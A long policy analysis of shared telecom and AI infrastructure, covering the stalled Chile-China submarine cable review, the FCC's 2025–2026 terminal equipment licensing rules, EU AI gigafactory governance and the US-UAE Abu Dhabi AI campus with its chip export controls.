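Alberto van Klaveren, then Chile's foreign minister, called the American accusation "absolutely false" and said the visa measure infringed on Chile's sovereignty. He had also stressed that the proposal was at an early stage, gCaptain reported. The Chinese embassy in Santiago accused Washington of disregarding Chile's sovereignty and acting in a "hegemonic" way. In these replies, neither van Klaveren nor the embassy addressed what China Mobile could do with the equipment once it was running.

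Chile could try to answer that question with conditions like those Google and Meta accepted for Pacific Light, such as staff approval, outside audits and a way to cut off traffic within 24 hours, but it would need people able to enforce them. Washington would probably object anyway, because it didn't consider such conditions enough in PLDC's case.

### A review with no end date

Kast inherited the application and has neither approved nor rejected it. In June, T13's *Cómo avanza el cable submarino de Google con el Estado* (2026) described the application as frozen while construction continued on Humboldt, a cable to Australia that Google is building with a Chilean state company. Like the Chinese cable, Humboldt will give South America a route to Asia that avoids North America, so every month of delay improves Google's position and weakens the business case for the Chinese cable.

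In July Subtel asked the Chinese company for more information while the government assessed the security implications, according to El Mostrador's *Cable China Express sigue en evaluación a cinco meses de crisis* (2026). The new foreign minister, Francisco Pérez Mackenna, said after meeting US Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the question was still open. CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos levanta sanción contra exministro Juan Carlos Muñoz* reported that the United States restored Muñoz's visa in August. He was out of office by then, and he later said that in hindsight he wouldn't have signed the decree.

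Judd had meanwhile declared the project over. In late September the minister now responsible, Louis de Grange, contradicted him on television. De Grange said the review was taking its natural course, no permits had been granted, and the ministry was asking the questions it would ask any applicant (CNN Chile's *Biministro De Grange confirma vigencia de proyecto de cable submarino chino*).

Two weeks later Chile's telecommunications undersecretary, Romina Garrido, went to Washington for talks with a Commerce Department program that helps other countries write commercial law. Submarine cables were the main subject, according to *Tras firma del Escudo de las Américas* (Palacios, 2026). The United States may get more from these talks than from the visas, because rules that Chile writes afterward could apply to every later cable.

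Kast traveled to China in November. The cable was not among the trip's priorities, according to BioBioChile's *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira* (2026). When Kast met Xi Jinping, Xi asked for freedom of investment but did not complain openly, T13's *El estilo de Xi Jinping y los sutiles mensajes* (2026) reported. Gilberto Aranda, an academic at the University of Chile, expects Chile to keep the project paused to avoid upsetting the United States, and says China still wants it (El Mostrador, *Gilberto Aranda*, 2026).

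A pause suits Kast because approval would provoke Washington, while a refusal would offend China, Chile's biggest trading partner, and require him to give a reason. An unfinished review avoids both problems and leaves China Mobile with nothing to appeal. The company has to decide how long to keep its money and its builder waiting.

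## The US rules of 2025 and 2026 on cable terminal equipment

The US government could only lobby against a cable from Chile to Hong Kong, but a cable that lands in the United States needs a license from the FCC. The FCC used to decide who must hold that license based mainly on who owned the cable. In orders of August 2025 and June 2026, it also began to consider who runs the terminal equipment at the American end.

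Under the ownership rule, which is still in place, a company needs a license if it controls a US landing station, or if it owns or controls at least 5 percent of a cable and uses the cable's US end. A company that only leased dark fiber and ran its own terminal equipment needed neither a license nor a security review. Team Telecom had warned the FCC that a company under a hostile government's control could take advantage of this gap.

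### The foreign-adversary test

The 2025 order relies on a list of "foreign adversaries" that the Commerce Department keeps. At the time it named China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the regime of the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The FCC treats a person or company as adversary-controlled if it meets any of four tests:

- It acts on the orders of a foreign adversary, or of someone whom an adversary directs or mostly finances.
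- It is a citizen of an adversary country and not a US citizen or permanent resident.
- It is a company with its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in an adversary country.
- It is a company anywhere in the world that any of these people or companies own or control. A stake of 10 percent can be enough, and so can a board seat or a contract.

The FCC had also proposed to cover anyone under a foreign adversary's "influence." It dropped the word because every major global company, including many that hold cable licenses, is subject to some influence from the Chinese government.

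The FCC now presumes that an applicant is unfit to hold a license if an adversary controls it, if it is on the FCC's Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk, or if it has lost an FCC license on security grounds. The American subsidiaries of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom all fall under the presumption.

An applicant can overcome it only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the test doesn't apply, that the license would pose no security risk, or that the security benefits would substantially outweigh the risks. NASCA, an association of cable owners, wanted the FCC to consider whether license conditions could contain the risk, but the FCC refused. In the Pacific Light case, Team Telecom had to give reasons for excluding PLDC. A similar company applying today would have to prove its case, and the FCC could reject the application without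 consulting Team Telecom.

The same presumption applies to any new landing in an adversary country, whoever owns the cable. Since 2017, the FCC had received only two applications that combined such a landing with a partner tied to an adversary country. One was for Pacific Light, and the other would have extended ARCOS-1, a Caribbean cable, to Cuba.

Cables that already land in China may keep operating, but their license holders must report annually on their ownership and operations. Trans-Pacific Express, which Google and Meta had cited as an existing link to mainland China, can therefore stay in service.

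### The 2025 ban on leases

The 2025 order also bars license holders from signing or extending a lease or indefeasible right of use that would let an adversary-controlled company "install, own, or manage" terminal equipment on a US cable (the rule is reprinted in the FCC's *Routine conditions*, 2026). A license holder that has carefully checked its customer, and reasonably believes the customer is not adversary-controlled, won't be penalized if that belief turns out to be wrong.

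NASCA objected that customers typically can't influence or control a cable. That is true of customers who buy lit capacity, and the ban doesn't stop adversary-controlled companies from buying it. The ban addresses customers who light the fiber themselves, and the objection is much less true of them.

Industry groups also disputed whether terminal equipment is part of the cable. NASCA argued that the equipment turns land signals into undersea signals, so it is as much part of the land network as of the cable. It suggested ending the cable at the optical distribution frame, a panel where the undersea fibers meet the fibers on land. The FCC replied that only the terminal equipment turns the cable's signals into signals for the land network, so the cable must extend that far. If the industry had won this argument, the FCC would have had a much weaker claim to license the companies that run the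 equipment.

The FCC decided not to require those licenses in 2025 because it didn't know how many companies would need them. It planned to count the owners and operators first.

### A license for whoever runs the machines

The order the FCC adopted on June 25, 2026 requires a license for anyone who owns or operates terminal equipment on a cable that lands in the United States. Most of these owners and operators automatically receive a "blanket license", according to *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), a summary of the order by the law firm Akin.

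Holders of a blanket license must have a plan to manage cyber and physical security risks and file yearly reports on their capacity. They must also accept that the FCC can revoke the license after notice and a hearing.

Adversary-controlled companies can't get the blanket license, nor can companies that have committed certain offenses in the past 20 years, such as lying to the government about national security. But the exclusion doesn't apply to equipment that a company owned or operated before the order took effect. A Chinese company that already runs terminal equipment in California can keep it, but must file a yearly report that includes where the equipment is and who owns it.

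Because the blanket license is automatic, a company can hold one without the FCC knowing that the company exists. An excluded company could also install equipment without telling the FCC. The FCC might find out from the cable owners' reports, which include some information about terminal equipment, but only its planned count is designed to find every company.

### Equipment and service providers

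The 2026 order also bars cable owners from adding principal equipment, meaning the main electronic parts of the system, if an adversary-controlled company produced it. This goes beyond the Covered List, which bans only named products and suppliers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, a second law firm's summary, "produced" includes design, development and assembly as well as manufacturing. HMN Tech, the Chinese firm that lost the SeaMeWe-6 contract, therefore couldn't supply the main electronics for a new cable connecting to the United States.

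Cable owners may not hire an adversary-controlled company to service their cables, or any company that can access the cables from an adversary country. An American contractor with a support center in Shanghai could be barred. The FCC made an exception for urgent repairs at sea, partly because the world has few repair ships. An owner that uses a banned repair company must tell the FCC within 30 days.

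The order also extends the ban to leases made by a license holder's customers, and by their customers in turn, but only where the lease would put terminal equipment in the hands of a company on the Covered List. Many adversary-controlled companies are not on that list. The FCC has to rely mainly on the new license requirement to keep them out of subleases.

### Ten standards for a faster review

Applicants that meet ten standards can normally skip Team Telecom's review. Each must certify the following:

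1. It already holds a license that the FCC granted after November 27, 2020 and that came with a security agreement. No new foreign investor has taken 10 percent or more since its last review. From 2028, a license from the previous five years will count, including one obtained through the fast track.
2. No adversary-controlled company owns even a small share of the cable, or has a financing deal, partnership or merger with the applicant that could affect how the cable runs.
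3. None of its senior officials is adversary-controlled, and none will work on the cable from an adversary country.
4. It will forbid customers, and their customers, to let an adversary-controlled company run terminal equipment.
5. It will report its leases and rights of use within 60 days of starting service, and every year after that.
6. The cable will not connect directly, or through a branching unit, to a cable that an adversary-controlled company owns or operates or that lands in an adversary country.
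7. It will meet stricter cyber and physical security standards.
8. It will report security incidents in writing within 72 hours.
9. It will tighten control over who can reach the system, both in person and over a network.
10. It will accept monitoring and inspection by the FCC and Team Telecom.

Several of these terms resemble what Google and Meta promised for Pacific Light, but the FCC has made them a general rule instead of negotiating them cable by cable. Team Telecom has 30 days to object to an application's exemption, and only over specific and credible concerns about that applicant or cable. Pacific Light's second application took 17 months. FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty argued that security and fast construction are not competing goals (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026).

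The first standard favors companies that have already been through the process. Google and Meta can cite the Pacific Light license of January 2022, but a newcomer whose ownership raises no concerns must still go through the ordinary review. That makes some sense, because the agencies already know a company they have supervised for years, but it also gives the largest owners another advantage over smaller rivals.

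### A 4 percent owner under each order

Suppose a Hong Kong company owns 4 percent of a new cable from California to Singapore. It wants to lease a fiber pair from one of the cable's license holders and install its own terminal equipment in a Los Angeles data center. A Japanese company with no Chinese shareholders wants to do the same.

| | Hong Kong company | Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2025 order | No license needed | No license needed |
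| Under the 2025 order | The license holder may not lease it the pair | Still no license needed |
| Under the 2026 order | Needs a license to run the equipment, and is excluded from the automatic one | Receives the automatic license and its duties |

A 4 percent share is below the 5 percent threshold, so neither company has to apply for a license as an owner. The 2025 presumption against adversary-controlled applicants therefore does not affect the Hong Kong company. The ban on leases does, because it prohibits the license holder from leasing the company the fiber. The company could ask the license holder to seek a waiver, but that requires evidence as strong as the evidence needed to overcome the presumption.

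The 2025 rule leaves two apparent gaps. It covers leases and rights of use, so it wouldn't clearly stop the Hong Kong company from lighting fiber it received as a co-owner. It also binds only license holders, so the company might have leased the fiber from one of their customers. The 2026 order closes both gaps by requiring a license for the equipment, no matter how the company got the fiber.

Neither order takes away the Hong Kong company's 4 percent share, but under the second standard, the other owners would lose the faster review because of it. They would have a reason to keep the company out from the start or buy its share, even though the FCC never ordered them to. Greenberg Traurig warns that the rules may put cables with many owners at a disadvantage for this reason.

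The Japanese company could also lose its place if a Chinese state firm bought 10 percent of it, because the FCC could then treat it as adversary-controlled. Co-owners therefore need to know who owns their partners and be told when that ownership changes.

### Which rules are in force

All of the 2025 rules are in force. The ban on leases took effect on November 26, 2025, and the last of the rules on July 8, 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026).

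Most of the 2026 rules had no effective date when the FCC (2026) published them on July 27. Some definitions and smaller provisions took effect on September 25. The FCC indefinitely postponed the new certifications, the yearly reports and most of the new conditions for cable owners. Akin expected the conditions for terminal equipment operators to apply 60 days after publication, but the FCC's notice also postpones all five sections that the order adds at the end of the cable rules.

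The 2026 rules cannot take full effect until the White House budget office reviews the paperwork they require. The 2025 rules took full effect eleven months after the vote. If the 2026 rules take as long, they will apply in full from about May 2027.

### Objections from three sides

Licensing terminal equipment operators met resistance within the government as well as from industry. In March 2026 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the White House on telecommunications, was unenthusiastic about the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA not Sold on New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals* (2026).

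After the vote, the FCC asked for comments on further conditions. INCOMPAS (2026), the network companies' trade association, asked the agency to finish counting the operators first and to clarify whom the blanket license covers. It has a point about the order, since the FCC said in 2025 that it needed the count to choose the right rules. The blanket license is automatic and places little burden on most holders, so the FCC could reasonably adopt it before finishing the count. Adding more duties without knowing how many small companies would bear them is harder to defend.

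INCOMPAS also opposed making cable owners police the companies that run equipment on their cables. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, wants the FCC to require it. It proposes that cable owners write security standards into their contracts with equipment operators, as a second way to enforce the rules.

The think tank's approach would help with operators the FCC doesn't know about, because a cable's owners are better placed to know who is using its fibers. But owners often compete with their customers. Google might have to inspect equipment that a rival uses to carry its own customers' data, and could use security as an excuse to make the rival's work difficult. A rule that required owners to report who operates equipment on their cable, and left inspection to the government, would avoid most of that conflict.

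China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the June order (ChinaTechNews, *FCC Tightens Grasp on Submarine Cable Oversight Amid Rising Security Concerns*, 2026). Beijing demanded that Washington withdraw the measures and treat Chinese firms fairly (Specht, *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables*, 2026). Three weeks before the vote, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had accused the United States of labeling purely commercial purchases as security risks (*GT Voice*, 2026).

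The complaint about fairness is partly right, because the test can exclude a company for where it is registered, regardless of what it has done. The FCC relies on the same argument about Chinese law that the security agencies made against PLDC. Beijing also reportedly held up the Southeast Asia-Japan 2 cable because of its Japanese manufacturer.

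## Jointly controlled AI data centers in 2026

The FCC can license whoever runs equipment on a cable that lands in the United States. It has no such power over a data center in another country, but the US government can exercise power over one through an American operator. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data, even data stored abroad.

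### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues compiled their list of 775 projects by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about "sovereign compute" for each of 193 countries. They searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed the information themselves before recording it. The projects are in 123 countries and are worth $360 billion in total.

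By investment value, American companies operated 48 percent of the projects, Chinese companies 5 percent, and companies from the host country 11 percent. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for the other 36 percent. If the records are right, the American share is between 48 and 84 percent, and it is 75 percent among projects with a known operator. Among projects with a known operator and reported AI uses, it is also about 75 percent.

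The method may inflate the American figure. The question included the phrase "partnerships with large companies", which could have brought in deals with American cloud providers and missed less publicized local projects. The researchers also think they undercounted Chinese operators, because public information about those operators is scarce.

The study's data predate two much larger shared projects. The European Union wants to keep its new AI data centers under European control. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) invited American companies to run and use a campus in Abu Dhabi.

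### EuroHPC's supercomputers

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Its members are the EU, European states (some outside the EU, such as Norway) and industry associations. EuroHPC's most powerful machine is JUPITER, at a research center in Jülich, Germany. It was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in France in 2027.

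EuroHPC owns JUPITER, and the Jülich center provides the site and operates it. EuroHPC paid about half of the cost, and Germany's federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. EuroHPC and Germany divide the computing time according to what they paid, so EuroHPC allocates about half to users across Europe and Germany allocates the rest.

In Intelsat, by contrast, a member's expected use of the satellites determined how much it had to invest. EuroHPC's rule suits supercomputers better, since nobody can predict years ahead how much computing a country's researchers will want. It also avoids many arguments, because each funder picks its own users without asking the others.

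### The gigafactory rules

EuroHPC's existing AI machines are mainly suited to mid-sized models. In January 2026 the EU's member states therefore adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which sets rules for "AI gigafactories". Each gigafactory would have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful of the existing machines.

Companies form a consortium that builds and runs a gigafactory and pays for most of it. The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating states must contribute at least as much. The consortium pays the rest, along with all the running costs.

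The regulation lets the EU either buy part of the equipment or promise to buy computing time of the same value. The tender that opened in July 2026 uses the second method, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece by a European digital policy group.

| Role | EuroHPC supercomputer such as JUPITER | Gigafactory, if the EU buys equipment | Gigafactory under the 2026 tender |
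|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner and building owner | The host center | The consortium or its partners | The consortium or its partners |
| Chip owner | EuroHPC | EuroHPC for its part, the consortium for the rest | The consortium |
| Operator | The host center | A company or center the consortium chooses | A company or center the consortium chooses |
| Users | People and organizations chosen by EuroHPC or the host country | The public funders' users and the consortium's customers | The public funders' users and the consortium's customers |

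The public can get more computing when governments pay for a share of the equipment than when they buy computing time. Suppose the equipment costs €3 billion. If the EU and a member state each pay 17 percent, or €510 million, they receive 34 percent of the computing time between them, and the consortium pays for the electricity. If each instead buys €510 million worth of time, the price also has to cover power, staff and profit. If those add 50 percent to the cost, the two would receive only about 23 percent between them.

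Buying computing time has advantages for the public funders too. They pay only once the gigafactory is working, and they never own aging chips. A guaranteed customer also makes it easier for the consortium to raise money.

If EuroHPC owns part of the equipment, it keeps it for at least five years. The consortium can then take it over, but must convert its remaining value into computing time for the EU. PLDC had no such exit from the Pacific Light cable. But the gigafactory rule protects a public funder whose term has ended. A similar rule for a partner that a government shuts out would have to provide compensation in money, because that partner couldn't use the computing time.

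### How much the EU has paid for

The EU plans to fund up to seven AI gigafactories. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reported that the EU hopes for more than €10 billion in public money and another €20 billion from private investors. So far it has committed only about €1 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for the years after 2027, and the states have to match both amounts.

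If the €1 billion the EU has committed were divided equally among seven sites, each would get about €143 million. The European Commission estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so the EU money would cover about 3 percent of that, or 6 percent if the states' minimum contribution is included. The share could be higher at first, because the consortiums will build in phases. Even so, the EU is asking for a lot of control for a small part of the cost.

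### Who can be kept out of a gigafactory

The company that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU, and owners established in the EU must control it. The tender may admit companies from countries outside EuroHPC to a consortium only if they come from listed partner countries or meet security requirements. A country can normally free its companies from these limits by signing a cooperation agreement with the EU.

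Suppliers that a consortium selects by tender have to meet the same conditions, and so do users from outside the EU. The FCC names a few foreign adversaries and lets most other companies apply, while the EU names its partners and decides on the rest.

The limits on suppliers can't be very strict, because the most advanced AI chips come from American companies. The regulation calls for a European supply chain only "as far as possible". It also lets EuroHPC negotiate chip contracts that any consortium can use, which may lower the price but won't change the supplier state. A gigafactory with only European owners would still depend on US export rules.

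Once a gigafactory is running, its public funders can veto certain decisions through a public governance body. The consortium needs this body's approval before it

- signs an access agreement with a company from outside the EU that might raise security concerns,
- changes its ownership or control, or moves critical equipment out of the EU, or
- significantly changes the purpose of the gigafactory.

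EuroHPC's governing board makes the decisions about this body. The states that fund a particular gigafactory vote in proportion to their contributions, and a decision needs 75 percent of all votes, including those of absent members. The EU holds half the votes on other gigafactory matters. If it also holds half here, a sole national funder can block any decision, but if two states split the national share equally, the EU and one state can outvote the other.

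### Large customers with their own rules

The consortium must find customers for the computing time that the public funders don't buy. The tender allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to be anchor customers that make a gigafactory commercially viable. These customers may run their own share of the capacity and the services they sell from it. Open Future found that such services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the gigafactory.

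Open Future objects that the hyperscalers most able to fill a gigafactory are those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The tender addresses this by requiring bidders to have a plan, with deadlines, to attract a wider range of European customers. That might work, but a consortium with €4 billion to recover will find it hard to turn down a large American customer while it waits for smaller European ones.

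An anchor customer is much like a company that runs its own terminal equipment on leased dark fiber, a type of company the FCC's ownership rule previously didn't cover. A gigafactory's governance body can refuse a worrying access agreement in advance, but once it approves one, it has much less say over what the customer does. If the customer is American, US law also still applies to it inside the gigafactory.

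The regulation leaves many of these details to a hosting agreement between EuroHPC and each consortium. The agreement must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU. Each January, the gigafactory's host must submit an audit report and data on how the EU's computing time was used. That annual report covers only the EU's share, so the funders would not learn from it what the other customers were doing.

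### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Companies often measure data centers by the electricity they can use, and 1 gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, was to lead a consortium with American partners under an agreement between the two governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

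The first gigawatt is a project called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it with OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, along with the American firms Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, as Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reported. The roles are split as follows:

- **Buildings.** Khazna, a G42 company, develops them.
- **Chips.** G42 probably owns them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks large data centers.
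- **Operation.** The companies said in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the computing cluster.
- **Use.** Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user.

At Pine Gap, Australia owns the land and the United States owns most of the equipment. In Abu Dhabi, the host's company probably owns the equipment as well, and the Americans run it. The two governments haven't announced a joint company, a shared vote or a division of the computing time. They share control more loosely, because each needs something the other has. The UAE has the site, power and money, and the United States has the chips.

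### Chips under license

Until July 2026, sending advanced AI chips to the UAE required an export license from the US Commerce Department. The 2025 agreement allowed for up to 500,000 chips a year, but the department approved them slowly. The first license for Nvidia chips covered only American companies with data centers in the UAE, and none of the chips were for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

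In November 2025 the department authorized 35,000 Nvidia chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in a US law and policy journal, the department had pressed the UAE to make its promised investments first. The United States used cable licenses in the same way after 1921, holding back an otherwise harmless cable to win concessions elsewhere.

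The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the sales. According to Just Security, the licenses also limited remote access from China. US law keeps export licenses confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 had to report its customers, how it had to protect model weights, or whether American officials could inspect the site. The UAE Embassy's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* promised a new "Gold Standard" for securing models, chips, data and access, but this goal imposes no duties.

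The first batch of chips had arrived by May 2026, according to SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). Neither government said how many chips it contained, and Just Security reports that G42 received no more before the rules changed in July.

### From licenses to a list

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

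| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 |
| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | No, unless the department adds them to the list |

Just Security wrote that the rule gives the UAE's government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that only approved entities get the chips. The rule's text supports Morgan Lewis on who can buy, but Just Security is right that the approved companies no longer need the licenses that carried the security conditions.

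The rule keeps the general US bans on dangerous uses and users, but it doesn't require G42 to report its customers or protect model weights. Approval depends on who receives the chips, and a company that rents time on them over the internet doesn't receive any. Just Security's main concern is that a Chinese firm renting computing time from an approved company might therefore fall outside the list.

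Two weeks earlier, the FCC had voted to license almost everyone who runs terminal equipment on a US cable. The Commerce Department, by contrast, was loosening controls on equipment that is arguably more sensitive. One reason may be that the UAE had become a close partner in the war with Iran, and the department cited that support in the rule. Just Security also points to the financial ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner, and says new US leadership might reverse the decision.

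### Making G42 an American company

G42's approval expires in April 2027 because the department expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by then. If they don't, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. Emirati officials reportedly promised that US investors would own most of G42. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

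The US government excluded a foreign owner in the Pacific Light case, but it is asking the foreign owner in this case, G42, to become an American company. If G42 does, American law would apply to it everywhere, including in the UAE. That could restore some of the oversight the government gave up in July, but not automatically, because US jurisdiction alone wouldn't require G42 to report its customers.

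This would require the UAE to give up some control. Its leading AI company would answer to two governments, and the U.S. government could give it orders about a data center on Emirati soil. The UAE would still control the land, the permits and the electricity. How much it gives up depends on what counts as a "U.S. company", which the rule doesn't define. Registering the company in the United States would be a much smaller concession than selling most of its shares.

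### The war with Iran

*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in early March 2026. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, which American aircraft use. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran struck Amazon data centers in Bahrain. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri et al.) quotes a spokesperson who called one target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy".

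Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites around the country. The ideas included underground halls, air defenses, and mountain sites for the most sensitive military computing (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone had approved the plan or what it would cost.

Putting military work in separate sites could also protect commercial users. Norway keeps military satellites off Svalbard's antennas partly to avoid doubt about the islands' peaceful status. In the UAE, one list covers chips approved for both the armed forces and private companies, so an enemy has more reason to see any large data center as a military target. But Iran attacked Amazon's sites, so even a purely civilian campus might not have been safe.

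War also makes the campus more expensive. Just Security assumed a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment a year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. A security company told Fattah and colleagues that protective walls and similar measures would add 5 to 7 percent to the cost. A foreign partner may lose more from interrupted service. Amazon's services in the region were still degraded six months after the first strikes.

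### What stood in December 2026

Khazna kept building through the war. By December 8 it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus*. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was entering commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and other systems, and preparations for the next phase had begun.

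Finished buildings don't show how much computing is available. The research firm TrendForce estimated in 2025 that 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 of Nvidia's servers, or 100,000 chips. G42's license from November 2025 covered about a third that many chips. Since July, G42 and its American partners have been able to bring in the rest without a license, but they haven't published how many chips they have. In November, Epoch AI expected the campus to reach its full gigawatt in early 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, and a decision to spread the campus over several sites could disrupt that schedule.

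### Which duties are public

The EU and the Abu Dhabi partners differ greatly in how much of their arrangement outsiders can read.

| Question | EU gigafactories | Abu Dhabi campus |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Public | No official statement, probably G42 |
| How the partners divide computing time | Public rule, with the details in each hosting agreement | Not public |
| Who can be refused | Public conditions for members, suppliers and users | Public list for chips, nothing public on remote users |
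| Security duties | Left to each hosting agreement | In confidential licenses, and none in the July rule |
| Reports and audits | Yearly audit of the EU's share, sent to EuroHPC's board | Required under the licenses, but the terms are not public |
| Who settles disputes | The Court of Justice of the EU | Not public |

How open the gigafactories are will depend on their hosting agreements, which will contain the security duties and the EU's powers of scrutiny. The 2026 regulation doesn't require anyone to publish these agreements. Google and Meta's security agreements for the Pacific Light cable show that governments can publish such terms in detail. EuroHPC could do the same and withhold only the technical details that would help an attacker.

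## How an AI data center differs from a cable or an antenna

The gigafactories and the Abu Dhabi campus raise many of the same questions as shared cables and ground stations. But some of the older answers depend on facts about fiber and antennas that aren't true of AI chips.

### Chips age faster than agreements

A US cable license runs for 25 years, and the fiber a company lays at the start can still carry traffic at the end. Cable owners replace the terminal equipment on shore, but the most expensive part stays on the seabed. In an AI data center, the chips are usually the most expensive part, and they are replaced several times during the building's life.

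Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of their AI hardware over about five or six years, while steel mills and railroads spread theirs over 40 to 45, according to Fortune (2026). Companies and investors disagree about the right period for chips. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended its own to 5.5 years, lowering its 2025 depreciation expense by $2.92 billion, according to the financial research firm Hudson Labs. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is more realistic. The chipmaker Nvidia replies that its customers chose four to six years after seeing how long chips stay useful, the National Law Review reports.

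The chips keep working for longer than any of these estimates. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts their physical life at seven to nine years and notes that Google's cloud service retired one Nvidia model nine years after its launch. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for openly released models, which anyone can run, will keep older chips profitable. Much of the disagreement is about what the chips are for, because a chip can answer users' questions cheaply long after it has become too slow to help train a leading model. A partner that joined a data center to train leading models may therefore find its share worth much less after three years, while a university could use the same chips for eight.

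Delay costs chip owners more than cable owners. Google and Meta waited 57 months for their Pacific Light license. If a company writes chips off evenly over five years, chips bought at the start of such a wait would have lost 95 percent of their book value by the end. Long notice periods have a similar effect. Australia's three-year period at Pine Gap would use up at least half of a chip's accounting life. A host that had to give five years' notice, as Argentina must at Neuquén, would get back a hall of nearly worthless chips.

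### The cost of dividing a cluster

On the Pacific Light cable, Google and Meta each run one fiber pair at full speed while PLDC's four pairs sit idle. Partners can divide a cable this way because each pair works independently. A large training run is harder to divide because its chips all work on one model and constantly exchange results.

Suppose three partners own equal shares of a cluster, and each wants to train a model that would take the whole cluster 90 days. If tripling the chips triples the speed, splitting the chips three ways makes all three wait 270 days. If they instead take turns with the whole cluster, they finish after 90, 180 and 270 days, so two finish much sooner and nobody finishes later. In practice, tripling the chips usually gives somewhat less than triple the speed, so the advantage of taking turns is smaller.

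Taking turns using the chips creates a risk that fiber owners don't have. The partner that goes last has paid for the chips but must rely on the others for 180 days before it can use them. A government could shut it out during that time, after the others have trained their models.

Smaller jobs, such as answering users' requests, are easier to divide because they need only a modest group of chips. Partners can split that work much as they would split fiber pairs, with each partner's chips in its own cage, as at El Segundo.

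Training may also become easier to spread across distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Leading labs train much larger models, and it is unclear whether the method can work at that scale. If it can, each partner could keep its chips at home and still join a shared training run.

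### Weights that nobody can take back

Excluding PLDC worked because its fibers are of little use without the landing station in California. Someone who copies a model's weights, by contrast, can run the model on any suitable chips, and closing the thief's account afterward doesn't prevent this. A person who taps a cable also keeps what they copied, but they lose access to later messages once the owners find the tap. A stolen model is complete from the first day, and it keeps its dangerous capabilities even as better models reduce its commercial value.

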